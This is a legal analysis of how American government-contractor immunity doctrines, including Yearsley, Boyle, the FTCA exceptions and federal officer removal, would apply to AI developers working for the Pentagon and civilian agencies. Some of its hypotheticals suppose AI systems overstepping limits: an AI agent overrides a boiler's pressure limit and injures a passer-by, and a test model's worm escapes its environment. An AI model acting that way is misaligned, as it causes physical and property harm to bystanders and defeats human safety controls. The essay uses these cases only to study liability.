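# Government contractor immunity and AI developers in a national-security race

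## Tort claims, sovereign immunity and AI companies' government work

Government contractor immunity is the usual name for a group of American legal rules that protect private companies from damages suits over work they do for the federal government. The name is loose, because some of the rules block a lawsuit at the outset, while others let it proceed but change who pays any damages. Judges created several of the rules, from 1940 onward, in cases about construction and military equipment. Congress wrote others for nuclear work, vaccines and antiterrorism products.

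These rules now matter to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them supply the Pentagon, and officials often describe the work as part of a race with China. If one of their systems hurts someone, the company may argue that it owes nothing because it was doing the government's work. The effect of that defense depends on what the injured person could have claimed without it.

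### What an injured person has to prove

A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence or selling a defective product, for which the injured person can sue for damages. Most American tort law is state law, and judges made most of it case by case.

To win a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable injury of a kind the law compensates. The duty arises without a contract. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so a stranger who has never used the company's product can sue.

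In one example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a developer's researchers test a new model's abilities by prompting it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a weakness in the test environment and damages millions of machines. The owners would have to show that a reasonable developer would have contained the test better. Proof that the company broke a safety statute or ignored industry practice would help them a great deal, but proof that it followed the regulations would not normally end the case. Causation can be harder to show, because someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, or which company developed it. Where a third party misused the model, courts also ask whether the developer could have foreseen the misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ on that question, as they already do over gun makers.

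Negligence law mainly protects bodies and property. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should extend it to economic and emotional injury when a model does something closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. He also proposes that courts adopt a "malfunction" rule, under which such behavior would get the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness.

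Product liability focuses on the product instead of the company's conduct. The plaintiff must show that a commercial seller's product was defective when it left the seller's hands and that the defect caused the injury. The defect may be a flaw in one unit, an unreasonably dangerous design, or a missing warning. A seller is liable for a flawed unit even if it was careful, but in many states design and warning claims closely resemble negligence claims. Whether an AI model counts as a "product" is unsettled. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found that the most common answer for software was no, unless it came inside a physical product. A year later, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a chatbot app go forward. Other courts may follow, but Ramakrishnan lists a developer's internal use of its own model among the situations that product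 liability covers poorly. Courts also impose strict liability, meaning liability even without carelessness, for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in a town, but they have been slow to add to that list.

Damages compensate victims and give companies a financial reason to prevent injuries. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing a $1 million injury. If it is liable, it expects to pay an average of $10,000 a year, so it benefits from any precaution that removes the risk and costs less than that. Judge Learned Hand used the same comparison in 1947 to define negligence. Under his test, a defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* times the loss *L*, or *B* < *PL*. Without liability, the developer expects to pay nothing, even though other people still face an expected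 loss of $10,000 a year.

The incentive has limits even without immunity. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so the threat of damages is weakest for the largest disasters. Ramakrishnan adds that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. He would prefer regulation in advance, and so would his 2024 co-authors if they had to choose. But the United States has little such regulation, so for now much of the legal pressure on developers to limit risk comes from tort law. An exemption from tort law would therefore remove a larger share of that pressure than it would in a heavily regulated industry.

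### When the defendant is the government

Sovereign immunity is the rule that nobody can sue a government without its consent. For much of American history, a person injured by a careless federal employee had to ask Congress for a private bill. The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) of 1946 replaced most of these bills with a general consent to be sued, making the United States liable for its employees' negligence "in the same manner and to the same extent as a private individual", under the law of the place where the negligent act occurred. But the victim must first file a claim with the agency, a judge decides the case without a jury, and punitive damages and strict liability are unavailable.

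The FTCA's definition of a federal agency also excludes contractors, so a victim ordinarily cannot use the Act to make the United States pay for a contractor's negligence. The Act's exceptions do not on their face protect contractors either, but courts have borrowed two of them in suits against contractors.

The discretionary-function exception bars suits over the government's own policy choices, even bad ones. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a suit by the family of an infant who caught polio from a vaccine. A court first asks whether the official had a choice. If a statute, regulation or policy prescribed a specific course, the exception does not apply. If the official did have a choice, the court asks whether it was the kind that rests on public policy. The family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data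 that the rules required, and the Court let that claim proceed. Under the same test, a decision to field an AI tool early despite a known error rate would probably fall within the exception, but a technician's failure to run a test that a regulation required would not.

The combatant-activities exception bars claims arising from the armed forces' combat activities in time of war. In *Johnson v. United States* (1948), a federal appeals court read it to cover both fighting and work that is necessary to and directly connected with actual hostilities. Navy ammunition ships had polluted the plaintiffs' clam farm in Washington State after the fighting ended, and the court held that the exception did not apply. Software that picks targets during a war fits that definition easily, but payroll software for the same army falls well outside it.

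Preemption instead rests on the Constitution, which makes federal law supreme, so federal law displaces conflicting state law, including tort law. Congress can preempt state law expressly. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute on medical devices barred state tort claims over a heart catheter that federal regulators had approved. Courts also infer preemption where a company could not obey both state and federal law, or where state law would obstruct a federal purpose. The defendant need not work for the government, and Medtronic was an ordinary manufacturer. An AI developer relying on preemption would argue that a state jury's verdict against it would contradict a decision that federal officials were entitled to make.

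### Five protections applied to one injury

Companies and commentators often use "immunity" to mean five different things, which a hypothetical case can help distinguish. A federal agency runs an office building's heating plant with an AI agent that a developer supplied under contract. The agent overrides a pressure limit, a boiler bursts, and a passer-by loses $1 million in medical costs and wages. In this example, the developer was careless and can pay, and there are no lawyers' fees or insurance.

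| Protection | What happens to the passer-by's claim | Developer pays | United States pays | Passer-by bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds in full | $1 million | $0 | $0 |
| Bar on being sued | Court dismisses it without deciding who was careless | $0 | $0 | $1 million |
| Defense to liability | Fails, if the developer proves the defense | $0 | $0 | $1 million |
| Cap on damages, here $250,000 | Succeeds up to the cap | $250,000 | $0 | $750,000 |
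| Full indemnity | Succeeds; the government covers the bill | $0 | $1 million | $0 |
| Substitution, where the FTCA allows the claim | Succeeds against the United States | $0 | $1 million | $0 |
| Substitution, where an FTCA exception applies | Court dismisses it | $0 | $0 | $1 million |

The passer-by recovers nothing under either a bar or a successful defense, but the developer faces more risk if it has to rely on a defense. A bar may mean it never has to hand over its test records. To use a defense, it will often have to produce those records and will normally carry the burden of proof, and it owes the full $1 million if it cannot prove every required fact.

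Indemnity is a promise by the government to pay the contractor's liability. Of the five, it is by far the best for the victim, who can still sue and has a solvent payer. It gives the company no incentive to prevent harm unless the government attaches conditions, such as refusing to cover willful misconduct or making the company pay the first part of any loss.

Substitution replaces the original defendant with the United States, so the victim can recover only what the FTCA allows. Congress gave federal employees this protection in the Westfall Act of 1988. In *United States v. Smith* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the employee stays protected even when an FTCA exception defeats the claim against the government, which can leave the victim unable to recover from either. The Westfall Act does not cover contractors, so a developer would need a separate statute to get the same treatment.

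### What the developers have signed

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The money committed can be far below the ceiling. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon had obligated just under $2 million to OpenAI at the time of award. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists the OpenAI agreement's value as $1,999,999 and its extended end date as June 2027.

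Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from most federal procurement rules. Standard clauses therefore do not apply automatically, and the parties have more room to negotiate. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that one standard clause requires an ordinary defense contractor to keep working while a dispute with the government is unresolved.

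The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) gives the most detailed account of these deals, based on more than 400 pages of heavily redacted records. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to warfighting, to advise the Pentagon on AI strategy, and to supply "risk forecasting" about dangers that future models might pose. The forecasting could hurt a developer in court, because a company that has warned its customer of a danger would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. The legal effect of the close collaboration is less clear, since it may leave both sides unsure whose design choice caused an injury.

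In 2026 the work moved onto classified networks. OpenAI signed its agreement on February 27. In May the Defense Department, which the administration calls the War Department, announced agreements for classified deployment with eight companies: SpaceX (the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover two secure environments. One handles information up to the secret level, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Anthropic is not among the eight because of a dispute with the department over limits on use. By September, the department was in the final stage of its move to other suppliers, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

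The companies agreed to let the Pentagon use their technology for "any lawful use", according to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald. Google's wording is "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters story carried in Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is "all lawful purposes", with stated limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. These phrases define what the customer may do, but they don't determine who pays for an accident, because a lawful use can still injure someone through the developer's carelessness. Permission to use a system in any lawful way is also not an instruction to build it in a particular way.

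OpenAI's own account would make it harder to claim later that the government was in charge. OpenAI wrote that it keeps "full discretion over our safety stack", runs the models in the cloud rather than handing them over, and has its own cleared engineers involved. However, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of the contract that calls for models with "minimal refusal rates", which would be good evidence that the government had asked for weaker safeguards. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the final contract contains the phrase.

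The public record of the Pentagon deals does not address liability to injured third parties. Neither OpenAI's published excerpts nor the War Department's announcement mentions it, and The Intercept reports no indemnity in the documents it obtained. This is only weak evidence that no indemnity exists, because the government blacked out large parts of those documents, including the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment.

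More is known about terms on the civilian side, from an undated enterprise agreement between OpenAI and agencies that buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing office. OpenAI promises to indemnify the agency against intellectual-property claims only. The agency gives no general indemnity in return, and the agreement states that it has no authority to give one. Officials may not commit money Congress has not appropriated, so an open-ended indemnity requires a statute. The agency does agree to pay for losses arising from its own acts in connection with its applications and content, though the same rule makes it doubtful that it could pay a large claim. Except for gross negligence or willful misconduct, each side's total liability under the agreement is capped at what the agency paid in the previous 12 months. New purchases may carry different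 terms because GSA issued AI-specific contract language, which was to take effect on October 19, 2026, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

That cap would not limit the passer-by's claim, because two parties cannot sign away the tort rights of someone who never agreed. The agreement gives outsiders no rights, but the passer-by needs none under it because a negligence claim comes from tort law. If the agency had paid OpenAI $100,000 over the year, the cap would limit what the agency could recover under the contract, but the passer-by could still sue OpenAI for the full $1 million. OpenAI would need a rule from a court or Congress to defeat that suit.

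## Carrying out the government's orders: Yearsley and GEO Group

The Yearsley defense is the oldest judge-made rule that a contractor can invoke. Under it, a company is not liable for harm it caused by doing what the government validly authorized and directed. Contractors and many courts have called the defense "derivative sovereign immunity", which implies that a contractor shares the government's immunity. The Supreme Court rejected that idea in 2016 and again in 2026, so the defense is much narrower than the nickname suggests.

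### From river dikes to text messages

The W.A. Ross Construction Company built dikes in the Missouri River under a federal contract to improve navigation. The dikes pushed the current toward the Nebraska bank, where it carried away about 95 acres of the Yearsleys' land. The company sped up the erosion by churning the water with the paddle wheels of its steamboats, though an appeals court found that the current would eventually have carried the land away anyway. The Yearsleys sued, and in *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940) the Supreme Court held that the company owed them nothing.

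The Court set two conditions. The government must have validly conferred the authority to do the work, meaning that the work was within Congress's constitutional power, and the company must not have exceeded that authority. The second condition was met because nobody disputed that the government had authorized and directed everything the company did. On the first, the Court reasoned that if the erosion was a "taking" of private property, the government had to pay for it, and the landowners could sue for the money in the Court of Claims, so the company had helped the government do something lawful. But the Court never decided whether the erosion was a taking. The appeals court had thought it was not, so the landowners may have had no claim against anyone.

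The erosion was also planned. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* (2025), the contract's specifications called for the river to wash the land away up to a point the government had chosen. Most tort suits concern accidents rather than planned harm, so *Yearsley* is an awkward precedent for them. In *Boyle v. United Technologies*, the Court later drew on *Yearsley* for a separate defense covering product designs.

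Campbell-Ewald, an advertising agency that ran recruiting campaigns for the Navy, tried to extend the rule further. It proposed sending text messages to young adults, and the Navy agreed on condition that the messages go only to people who had opted in to such marketing. In May 2006 a subcontractor sent the text to more than 100,000 people. One of them, Jose Gomez, was nearly 40 and said he had never consented. He sued under a federal statute that allows $500 for each unlawful automated text, or up to $1,500 if the violation is willful. Nobody could sue the Navy under that statute, and the agency argued that it shared the Navy's immunity.

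In *Campbell-Ewald Company v. Gomez* (2016), the Court held that contractors do not share the government's "unqualified immunity from liability and litigation". At that stage of the case, the Court had to read the evidence in Gomez's favor, and on that reading Campbell-Ewald had violated both federal law and the Navy's explicit instructions. Campbell-Ewald could be held liable even though its subcontractor had sent the messages. The Reason Foundation notes that the three dissenting justices disagreed only about an unrelated procedural question.

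The defense still works when the government gives detailed instructions and the contractor follows them. Product Law Perspective (2024) describes a suit that General Electric won over its work on nuclear reactors for the Navy. The plaintiff accepted that the government had authorized and directed the company's main activities, and offered no evidence that the company had departed from the Navy's instructions.

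### The detainees' suit against GEO Group

Until 2026, the federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a contractor could use *Yearsley* to avoid trial. They split 5–3 on whether a contractor could appeal immediately when a trial judge rejected the defense, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case*.

GEO Group runs a detention center in Aurora, Colorado, for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Alejandro Menocal, whom ICE held there in 2014, sued on behalf of the detainees over two policies that reduced GEO's labor costs. One required detainees to clean the common areas without pay, under threat of penalties as severe as 72 hours in solitary confinement. The other paid them $1 a day for jobs such as cooking and laundry. Menocal claimed that the first policy violated a federal ban on forced labor and that the second unjustly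 enriched GEO under Colorado law.

GEO answered that ICE had authorized and directed both policies through its contract. The trial judge rejected this defense in 2022, finding that the contract contained no such instruction and that GEO had developed the policies independently and had "far exceeded its contractual obligations". The case was headed for trial, but GEO appealed immediately.

Parties in federal court normally cannot appeal until the trial court has finished. Courts make an exception for a small class of rulings that a later appeal could not fix, and a ruling that denies a true immunity often qualifies. Such an immunity includes a right not to stand trial, which defendants lose once the trial takes place, even if they win.

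On February 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *GEO Group v. Menocal* that a contractor cannot immediately appeal a ruling that denies it the *Yearsley* defense. Justice Kagan, writing for seven justices, reasoned that an immunity protects its holder whether or not the holder broke the law, while *Yearsley* protects a contractor only if it acted lawfully, within the limits of a valid authorization. *Yearsley* is therefore a defense to liability, and if a trial judge wrongly rejects it, an appeals court can reverse the final judgment. Kagan added that sovereign immunity belongs to the government and does not pass to its agents.

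The other two justices agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning. Justice Thomas thought courts should not create any exceptions to the rule on final judgments, because Congress has reserved that job for statutes and formal rulemaking. Justice Alito found Kagan's test too simple, because qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated clearly established rights, often depends on whether the official broke the law, and officials can still appeal early. He would ask whether making the defendant wait to appeal endangers an important public interest. A contractor on a national-security project might prefer that test, but Alito found the risk that mistaken rulings would disrupt the executive branch too small to justify early appeals.

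The Department of Justice had also sided with the detainees on this point, against ICE's own contractor. It called derivative sovereign immunity "something of an oxymoron" and used the older law of agency to explain the defense. A sheriff has a legal privilege to arrest suspects and can share it with a helper, who then acts lawfully too. An immunity is personal and cannot be shared, so a contractor can receive the government's right to do something but not its protection from suit for doing something wrong.

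The department opposes holding GEO liable under state law for the $1 wage, and it described the Yearsley defense as critically important to contractors. But it said that contractors can include the risk of lawsuits in their prices, and that it knew of no reluctance to work for the government in the parts of the country where courts already refused early appeals. This is some evidence against the argument that AI developers will turn down government work unless they have immunity from suit. It is not conclusive, because the losses from an AI accident could be much larger and harder to price than those from a dispute over detainees' pay.

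### What the wait costs

A contractor that loses on *Yearsley* before trial can now appeal only after the trial. By then the plaintiff will usually have questioned witnesses under oath and read the company's messages with the agency, because a judge often needs that evidence to decide what the government directed.

The delay also raises the price of a settlement. Suppose a judge has rejected a developer's defense, and the plaintiff is certain to win $1 million unless an appeals court disagrees. The developer thinks it has an 80% chance of winning the appeal. An appeal costs $100,000 and a trial costs $600,000. If the developer could appeal first, it would pay for the appeal and have a 20% chance of also paying for the trial and the damages, for an expected cost of $420,000. If it has to wait, it pays for the trial and the appeal and has a 20% chance of owing the damages, for an expected cost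 of $900,000. A developer with a strong defense would therefore pay more than twice as much to settle.

Contractors' lawyers dislike this result. Haynes Boone's *Ramish in Westlaw Today* (2026) argues that it puts contractors at "intolerable risk merely for following government direction" and that taxpayers will bear some of the cost. The Justice Department also expected contractors to pass litigation costs on to the government. But early appeals can delay plaintiffs' cases. The Cato Institute's *GEO Group v. Menocal* notes that the detainees sued more than a decade ago and still had not had a trial, partly because of GEO's appeal. That appeal took more than three years.

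A contractor can still get an early appeal if the trial judge certifies the ruling for immediate review and the appeals court agrees to hear it. The ruling must involve a controlling question of law on which there is substantial ground for disagreement. The Justice Department urged judges to be open to certifying such rulings, partly because some of these suits could burden the government with demands for confidential or classified information. But many disputes under *Yearsley* are about facts, such as what an official told the company to do, and those are poor candidates for certification.

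The department also thought that contractors had stronger defenses than *Yearsley*, including preemption and intergovernmental immunity. Intergovernmental immunity stops states from regulating the federal government directly or treating it and its contractors worse than others. On May 18, 2026, the Supreme Court asked for the government's views on whether this immunity lets GEO pay detainees $1 a day (Spezzamonte, 2026, *Justices Seek SG's Input In GEO Group Immunity Case*). The immunity would probably help an AI developer less, because ordinary negligence law applies to every company alike.

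### Moving the suit to federal court

A contractor that cannot avoid a trial may still be able to move the case to federal court. Injured people often file tort suits in state court, and a defendant usually cannot "remove" such a suit to federal court just because it has a federal defense. If a Californian sued a California-based developer in California state court, the case would ordinarily have to stay there. The federal officer removal statute is an exception. Congress passed an early version in 1833, after South Carolina moved to prosecute federal customs officials for enforcing federal law.

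A contractor must meet three requirements to use the statute. It must have been "acting under" a federal officer, the suit must be "for or relating to" an act done under that federal authority, and the contractor must have a colorable federal defense. "Colorable" means plausible, so the contractor does not have to show that it will win.

The Supreme Court read the second requirement broadly in *Chevron USA Inc. v. Plaquemines Parish, Louisiana*, decided on April 17, 2026. In 2013, Louisiana parishes had filed 42 suits in state court against oil companies under a coastal protection law. Among other things, they challenged how Chevron's corporate predecessor had drilled for oil during the Second World War, when it was also refining aviation gasoline for the military. An appeals court had sent the case back to state court because the federal contract covered the refining but did not specify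 how the company should obtain its crude oil.

Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that the connection was close enough. Much of the oil from the field went into the company's own aviation gasoline, and the government had pressed for more production. A company does not have to show that its federal duties required the disputed conduct, as long as the connection is not "tenuous, remote, or peripheral". Justice Jackson agreed with the result but would have required a causal link, which she found in the company's need for crude to fill its federal orders. Justice Alito took no part. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the company had acted under a federal officer.

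McWaters, Farr and Hutchinson (2026) argue in *Federal Officer Removal After Justices' La. Pollution Ruling* that the decision gives companies "great latitude" to reach federal court. A developer that runs a model for an agency would have a good argument for removal if the model injured someone during that work. It might also try to remove a suit over the training of its general-purpose model, on the theory that the model went into government systems much as the crude went into aviation gasoline. Removal would be harder if the injured person had used an ordinary consumer chatbot. As an example of too weak a link, the Court cited an oil company's advertising to consumers about climate change, which did not relate to its production for the government decades earlier. The Court held in *Watson v. Philip Morris* (2007) that even a closely regulated company does not act under a federal officer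 merely by obeying regulations, so compliance alone does not justify removal either.

A federal judge would still apply the state's negligence rules after removal, but removal can delay the case. Congress allows an immediate appeal when a federal judge sends one of these suits back to state court, so a contractor can appeal early over the choice of court even if it cannot do so over its Yearsley defense. The parties in *Chevron* were still arguing about the choice of court thirteen years after the parishes sued.

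### A model run under broad instructions

A developer could win removal to federal court and then lose on *Yearsley*, because a connection to federal work is much easier to show than a government instruction. For example, the contract for the AI agent that overrode a pressure limit and burst a boiler might have told the developer to run the heating plant safely and keep costs down, and left the details to the company.

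The agency clearly had the power to hire someone to heat its building. But if the defense works as the Justice Department described it, the developer can rely only on a right that the government itself has. The government may take land if it pays for it, as in *Yearsley*, but it has no similar right to burst boilers through carelessness. Under the FTCA, it is generally liable when its own employees are careless. A court could therefore find that the agency validly authorized the project but not the careless act.

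The developer would have more trouble showing that the government directed what it did. The developer chose the model and decided which controls the agent could override, much as GEO developed its own labor policies under a contract that did not call for them. The developer could reply that W.A. Ross used its paddle wheels and still won, but the paddle wheels hastened a result that the government wanted, and nobody at the agency wanted the boiler to burst. Arguing that the agent acted unpredictably would not help much either. Campbell-Ewald could not avoid liability by blaming a separate company, and a developer would probably do no better by blaming its own software.

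The agency's approval of the settings could help the developer, depending on what the agency knew. If officials reviewed and accepted the override, the developer could say that it carried out their decision. If they relied on the developer's false assurance that it had tested the agent properly, the case would look more like the Navy's reliance on Campbell-Ewald's mailing list.

The developer's defense would be strongest if an official had ordered the developer in writing to disable the pressure limit, for example to keep the building open during a cold spell. The result would then depend on whether the official could lawfully give that order. If a safety regulation prohibited the order, the developer would probably lose the defense, and the discretionary-function exception would not protect the United States either. If no rule prohibited the order and it reflected a policy choice, both the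 developer and the United States could escape liability, and the passer-by would bear the $1 million loss.

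## Building to the government's design: Boyle v. United Technologies

A company that sells the government a product, such as a helicopter or an AI model, may have a broader defense than the one in *Yearsley*. The government contractor defense, which the Supreme Court established in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), bars some claims over a defective design if the government approved that design. *Boyle* concerned the escape hatch of a military helicopter.

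### The copilot who could not get out

On April 27, 1983, a Marine Corps helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he could not escape. His father sued Sikorsky, the division of United Technologies that had built the helicopter, under Virginia tort law. He claimed that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, which made it useless under water pressure once the helicopter was submerged, and because other equipment obstructed the handle. He also claimed that Sikorsky had caused the crash by improperly repairing the flight control system. The jury awarded him $725,000 in a general verdict, without specifying which claim it had accepted.

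An appeals court threw out the award. It found too little proof that Sikorsky's repair, rather than the Navy's own maintenance, had caused the malfunction. It also held that a "military contractor defense" protected the company from liability for the hatch. Lower courts had been developing such defenses for years, partly from *Yearsley*, as Arnold & Porter's *Covering the Contractors* (2017) recounts. The father argued to the Supreme Court that no federal law supported the defense, but the Court rejected that argument by five votes to four.

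Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, conceded that courts usually need a statute before they displace state law. He relied on an exception for a few areas of "uniquely federal interests", where judges may write the federal rule themselves. The Court had already recognized two such areas: the government's rights and duties under its own contracts, and the liability of federal officials for their official acts. The suit against Sikorsky fell under neither, but Scalia thought it was close to both because the claim arose from a federal contract and the company was doing the government's work. He added that holding contractors liable would affect the government, since they would either refuse to build its designs or charge more for them.

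To displace state law, there had to be a significant conflict between it and federal policy, as well as a federal interest. Scalia gave two examples without such a conflict. In the first, the government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not how to build it. If state law requires a certain safety feature, the manufacturer can include it and still deliver the cooling, so an injured person's suit can go ahead. In the second, a procurement officer orders stock helicopters by model number, and they happen to have hatches that open outward. The government has no real interest in that feature, so the suit can also go ahead. Boyle's helicopter was different because the government's specifications showed the hatch that his father called defective. Sikorsky could not follow them and also install the hatch that the father said Virginia law required.

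Scalia still needed a principle for deciding which conflicts mattered. The appeals court had relied on *Feres v. United States* (1950), which held that the FTCA does not cover injuries to service members in the course of their service. The court reasoned that a soldier who could not sue the government should not be able to get the same money from it indirectly, by suing a contractor that would then raise its prices. Scalia thought *Feres* would bar too many suits, including a soldier's suit over a stock helicopter. It would also bar too few, because it would not stop a civilian from suing the maker of a fighter plane over engine noise. Scalia thought state juries should have no say over the engines of fighter planes, whoever was suing.

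Scalia chose the FTCA's discretionary-function exception instead. Designing military equipment often involves a trade-off between safety and combat effectiveness, and the exception would have protected the Navy's choice if it had built the helicopter itself. Scalia saw little sense in letting a jury review the same choice just because the Navy had hired a company, especially when the company would pass most or all of the cost back to the government.

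Under the resulting test, a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

1. Approval: the United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. Conformity: the equipment conformed to them.
3. Warning: the supplier told the United States about dangers that the supplier knew of and the United States did not.

The approval and conformity conditions together ensure that a government officer, and not merely the contractor, considered the feature that caused the injury. The warning condition removes a reason for contractors to hide dangers. Without it, a contractor might lose the sale by disclosing a danger but would face no liability for hiding it.

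The father had proposed a stricter test, which another appeals court used. It would have protected a contractor only if it had played almost no part in the design, or if it had warned the government of the risks and of safer alternatives it reasonably knew about and the government had clearly told it to proceed. Scalia answered that an official can make a policy judgment about a design no matter who drew it up, and that the stricter test would discourage contractors from helping with designs. His answer matters a great deal to AI developers because they do nearly all of the design work on their models.

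Sikorsky did not win outright. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the appeals judges to clarify whether they had weighed the evidence themselves, which was the jury's job. Like a contractor that relies on *Yearsley*, one that relies on *Boyle* may therefore have to go through a trial.

### A rule that Congress had not passed

Justice Brennan, joined by Justices Marshall and Blackmun, objected that contractors had asked Congress for this protection and had not received it. Members had introduced bills in 1979, 1981, 1984, 1986 and 1987 to limit contractors' liability or have the government cover it. Brennan also noted that Sikorsky's lawyer and the government's lawyer had both disclaimed any reliance on the discretionary-function exception, and that Sikorsky's had done so even when the justices prompted him. Justice Stevens dissented separately, arguing that Congress was better placed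 to balance an efficient military program against the rights of injured people.

Brennan thought the new defense would extend to anything built to the government's order, from the space shuttle to the elevators in a federal building. He also noted that if the helicopter had crashed three miles farther out, a federal statute on deaths at sea would have given the family a claim with no express contractor defense. He therefore could not see how a similar claim under Virginia law threatened federal policy. Scalia replied that the contractor defense might apply at sea too.

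The objection about judicial power persists. In *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption*, Clark (2025) observes that Scalia generally disfavored judge-made federal law, and considers whether the Constitution itself could justify the rule. The present Court has kept the rule but reads it narrowly. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026), a six-justice majority wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the very thing the plaintiff is suing over.

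Brennan also disputed the economics. He argued that contractors will design safer equipment if they expect to pay for soldiers' deaths, and that the government may be better off as a result because it bears much of the cost when its own people die. He added that the Court had refused in other cases to treat higher prices as a reason to shield the government's suppliers from ordinary costs.

Suppose an agency buys an AI tool that will cause an expected $500,000 of injuries to outsiders, and a $200,000 safeguard would prevent them. A liable developer will add the safeguard and raise its price by $200,000. If *Boyle* protects the developer, the agency can omit the safeguard and save $200,000 while outsiders lose $500,000. Scalia's argument is stronger when the safeguard has a cost that a jury could easily overlook. If the safeguard would also slow the tool enough to cost the agency $1 million,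 omitting it is the better choice, but liability would still add $500,000 to the tool's price. *Boyle* lets officials make that comparison, which is reasonable only if they actually make it.

### When approval is only a signature

Brennan had warned that approval might amount to a "rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, soon faced that problem in *Trevino v. General Dynamics Corp.* (1989). In the 1960s the Navy had converted a missile submarine, the *Grayback*, to carry divers. The Navy's requirements ran to 339 pages, but only two pages and a one-page diagram covered the chamber through which the divers would leave and return. General Dynamics turned these into 71 pages of working drawings, and a government employee signed every drawing in a box marked "approved".

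The Navy wanted a diver inside an air-filled bubble to be able to work all the controls for draining the chamber. General Dynamics put the control for the ventilation valve outside the bubble, with no gauge or interlock to prevent a vacuum. In January 1982, five divers drained the chamber while the valve was only partly open, and the vacuum killed them. The Navy had never done a formal safety review of the system. The trial judge assigned 80% of the fault to General Dynamics and 20% to the Navy.

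The Fifth Circuit upheld the judgment against the company, reasoning that officials who merely accept a contractor's work do not exercise the discretion that *Boyle* protects. The divers' families had sued under the same deaths-at-sea statute that Brennan had cited, but the court treated the defense as available in principle, which supports Scalia's reply to him.

A contractor can write the specifications itself and still satisfy the approval condition, as the Fifth Circuit noted in 2000, but officials have to engage with them. The specifications also have to be precise about the work in dispute. After Hurricane Katrina, flood victims sued a company that had worked in New Orleans for the Army Corps of Engineers. An umbrella contract set out general requirements and left more specific plans for the Corps to approve later. In 2010 the Fifth Circuit found the specifications for the disputed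 work too imprecise and revived the suit. Contractors did better in a later case about federal drainage work in the same city. Inside Government Contracts (2017) describes that decision as proof that a good record of the government's review can protect even "rudimentary or general construction features".

The drainage case also shows that some courts apply *Boyle* outside the military. According to *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 1* (2026), the Third, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have applied it to civilian contracts, while the Ninth Circuit has generally limited it to military equipment. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where most frontier developers are headquartered. A developer that sells an agency software for processing benefits could therefore lose the defense in San Francisco but keep it in Philadelphia. Courts also disagree about whether *Boyle* covers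 services, which could matter to developers that sell access to models on their own servers instead of delivering equipment.

The defense also depends on the type of claim. *Boyle* concerned a design defect. If one helicopter leaves the factory with a cracked bolt, that is a manufacturing defect. The helicopter does not conform to the specifications, and the defense normally fails. Plaintiffs sometimes allege both design and manufacturing defects, as John Bailey's family did in the Fifth Circuit's *Bailey v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1993) after an aircraft stayed in a steep bank instead of leveling out. Copies of a software model are normally identical, so the nearest equivalent of a cracked bolt would be a corrupted file or the wrong version on a server. Most suits over AI models would instead concern design or missing warnings.

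Claims over missing warnings need separate treatment because a warning to the government may not reach the user. A supplier that told the Navy about a danger has met *Boyle*'s warning condition for a design claim, but that does not necessarily defeat a diver's claim that the supplier should have put a label on the valve. On *Boyle*'s logic, the supplier would have to show that the government decided what users should be told and that the label would have contradicted that decision.

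### A general model sold to everyone

Suppose an agency buys access to a commercial chatbot to answer the public's questions about household chemicals. The chatbot tells someone to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure them. The agency bought a stock product, much like the procurement officer in Scalia's example who ordered stock helicopters. No official asked for the faulty advice or for the design that produced it, so the developer's *Boyle* defense would almost certainly fail.

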